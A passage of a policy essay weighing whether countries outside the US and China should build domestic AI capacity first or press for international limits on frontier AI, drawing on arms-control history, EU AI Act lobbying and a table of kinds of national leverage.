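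Burnham wants the Group of 20's leaders to adopt an AI compact in Manchester in November 2027. According to a Politico analysis summarised by the Greek site Enikos, he will need the consent of both the United States and China, and the American government opposes international regulation. Britain would chair the meeting and draft its agenda, but either superpower could still refuse.

### Capacity or restraint first

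Supporters of domestic capacity say that a government cannot obtain restraint from others if it has nothing to bargain with. This is why Europe 2031 puts Europe's agency before everything else. In July 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford recommended that Britain control the computing behind its critical services and develop advanced AI with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, in a consortium modelled on CERN and Airbus. The consortium would create work for researchers like them, but their concern about control is serious, because foreign cloud providers could make servers in British data centres unusable.

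The history of arms control gives this side some support. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972, after the Soviet arsenal had largely caught up. The United States has opened a bilateral dialogue on AI with China but not with the European Union or the United Kingdom.

But Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons, began the campaign for a treaty against their spread at the United Nations in 1958, ten years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. It could put the idea on the agenda, though the treaty still needed American and Soviet support. The Norwegian and Finnish appeal may have a similar use, even if neither country can enforce it.

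People who want restraint worry first that once a government has invested in an AI company, the company will lobby against limits, and the ministers who funded it may do the same. For example, during negotiations over the EU's AI Act in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the large models that underlie other AI products, and proposed codes of conduct instead. France's main hope in AI was Mistral, then a few months old, and Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha. The final law kept binding rules, but promising national companies had given governments a reason to resist them.

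The effect extends beyond model developers. In July 2025, Mistral and ASML joined other European companies in asking the EU to delay parts of the Act for two years.

However, Canada, Germany and the United Arab Emirates all invest heavily in AI, and their leaders endorsed the Norwegian and Finnish appeal. Canada announced its investment in Cohere about five weeks later. This shows that a government can support domestic AI and international limits together, but these countries' companies had little to lose, because the appeal concerns the most advanced models, which they do not make.

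Some kinds of capacity create a stronger interest in rapid development than others.

| What a country has | What it can influence | What it gains if frontier development speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| A large regulated market | Conditions for selling models there | Better products, but no direct profit from the race |
| An evaluation institute | Evidence and testing standards | More demand for its work, but less time to do it |
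| A needed input, such as ASML's machines | Who can make advanced chips | More sales |
| Joint purchasing | Conditions in public contracts | Better systems to buy, and perhaps more sales for its suppliers |
| A frontier developer | Its own models and perhaps its rivals' practices | Revenue, but also pressure to keep up |

A government that wants bargaining power without a strong stake in the race would therefore do better to start by evaluating AI models and setting market rules than by building a frontier developer. Evaluation and market rules would give it less power over Washington than a scarce input would, but it can use them immediately. That matters because Leicht and Forethought both expect leverage to decline over time.

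The Nordic and Baltic countries are trying to pursue both aims. In November 2026 their digital ministers adopted a joint statement about relying on too few suppliers. At the same meeting, Norway announced that frontier AI safety would be its main priority when it chairs their digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). None of these countries has a frontier developer to protect, which makes it easier for them to ask for restraint.
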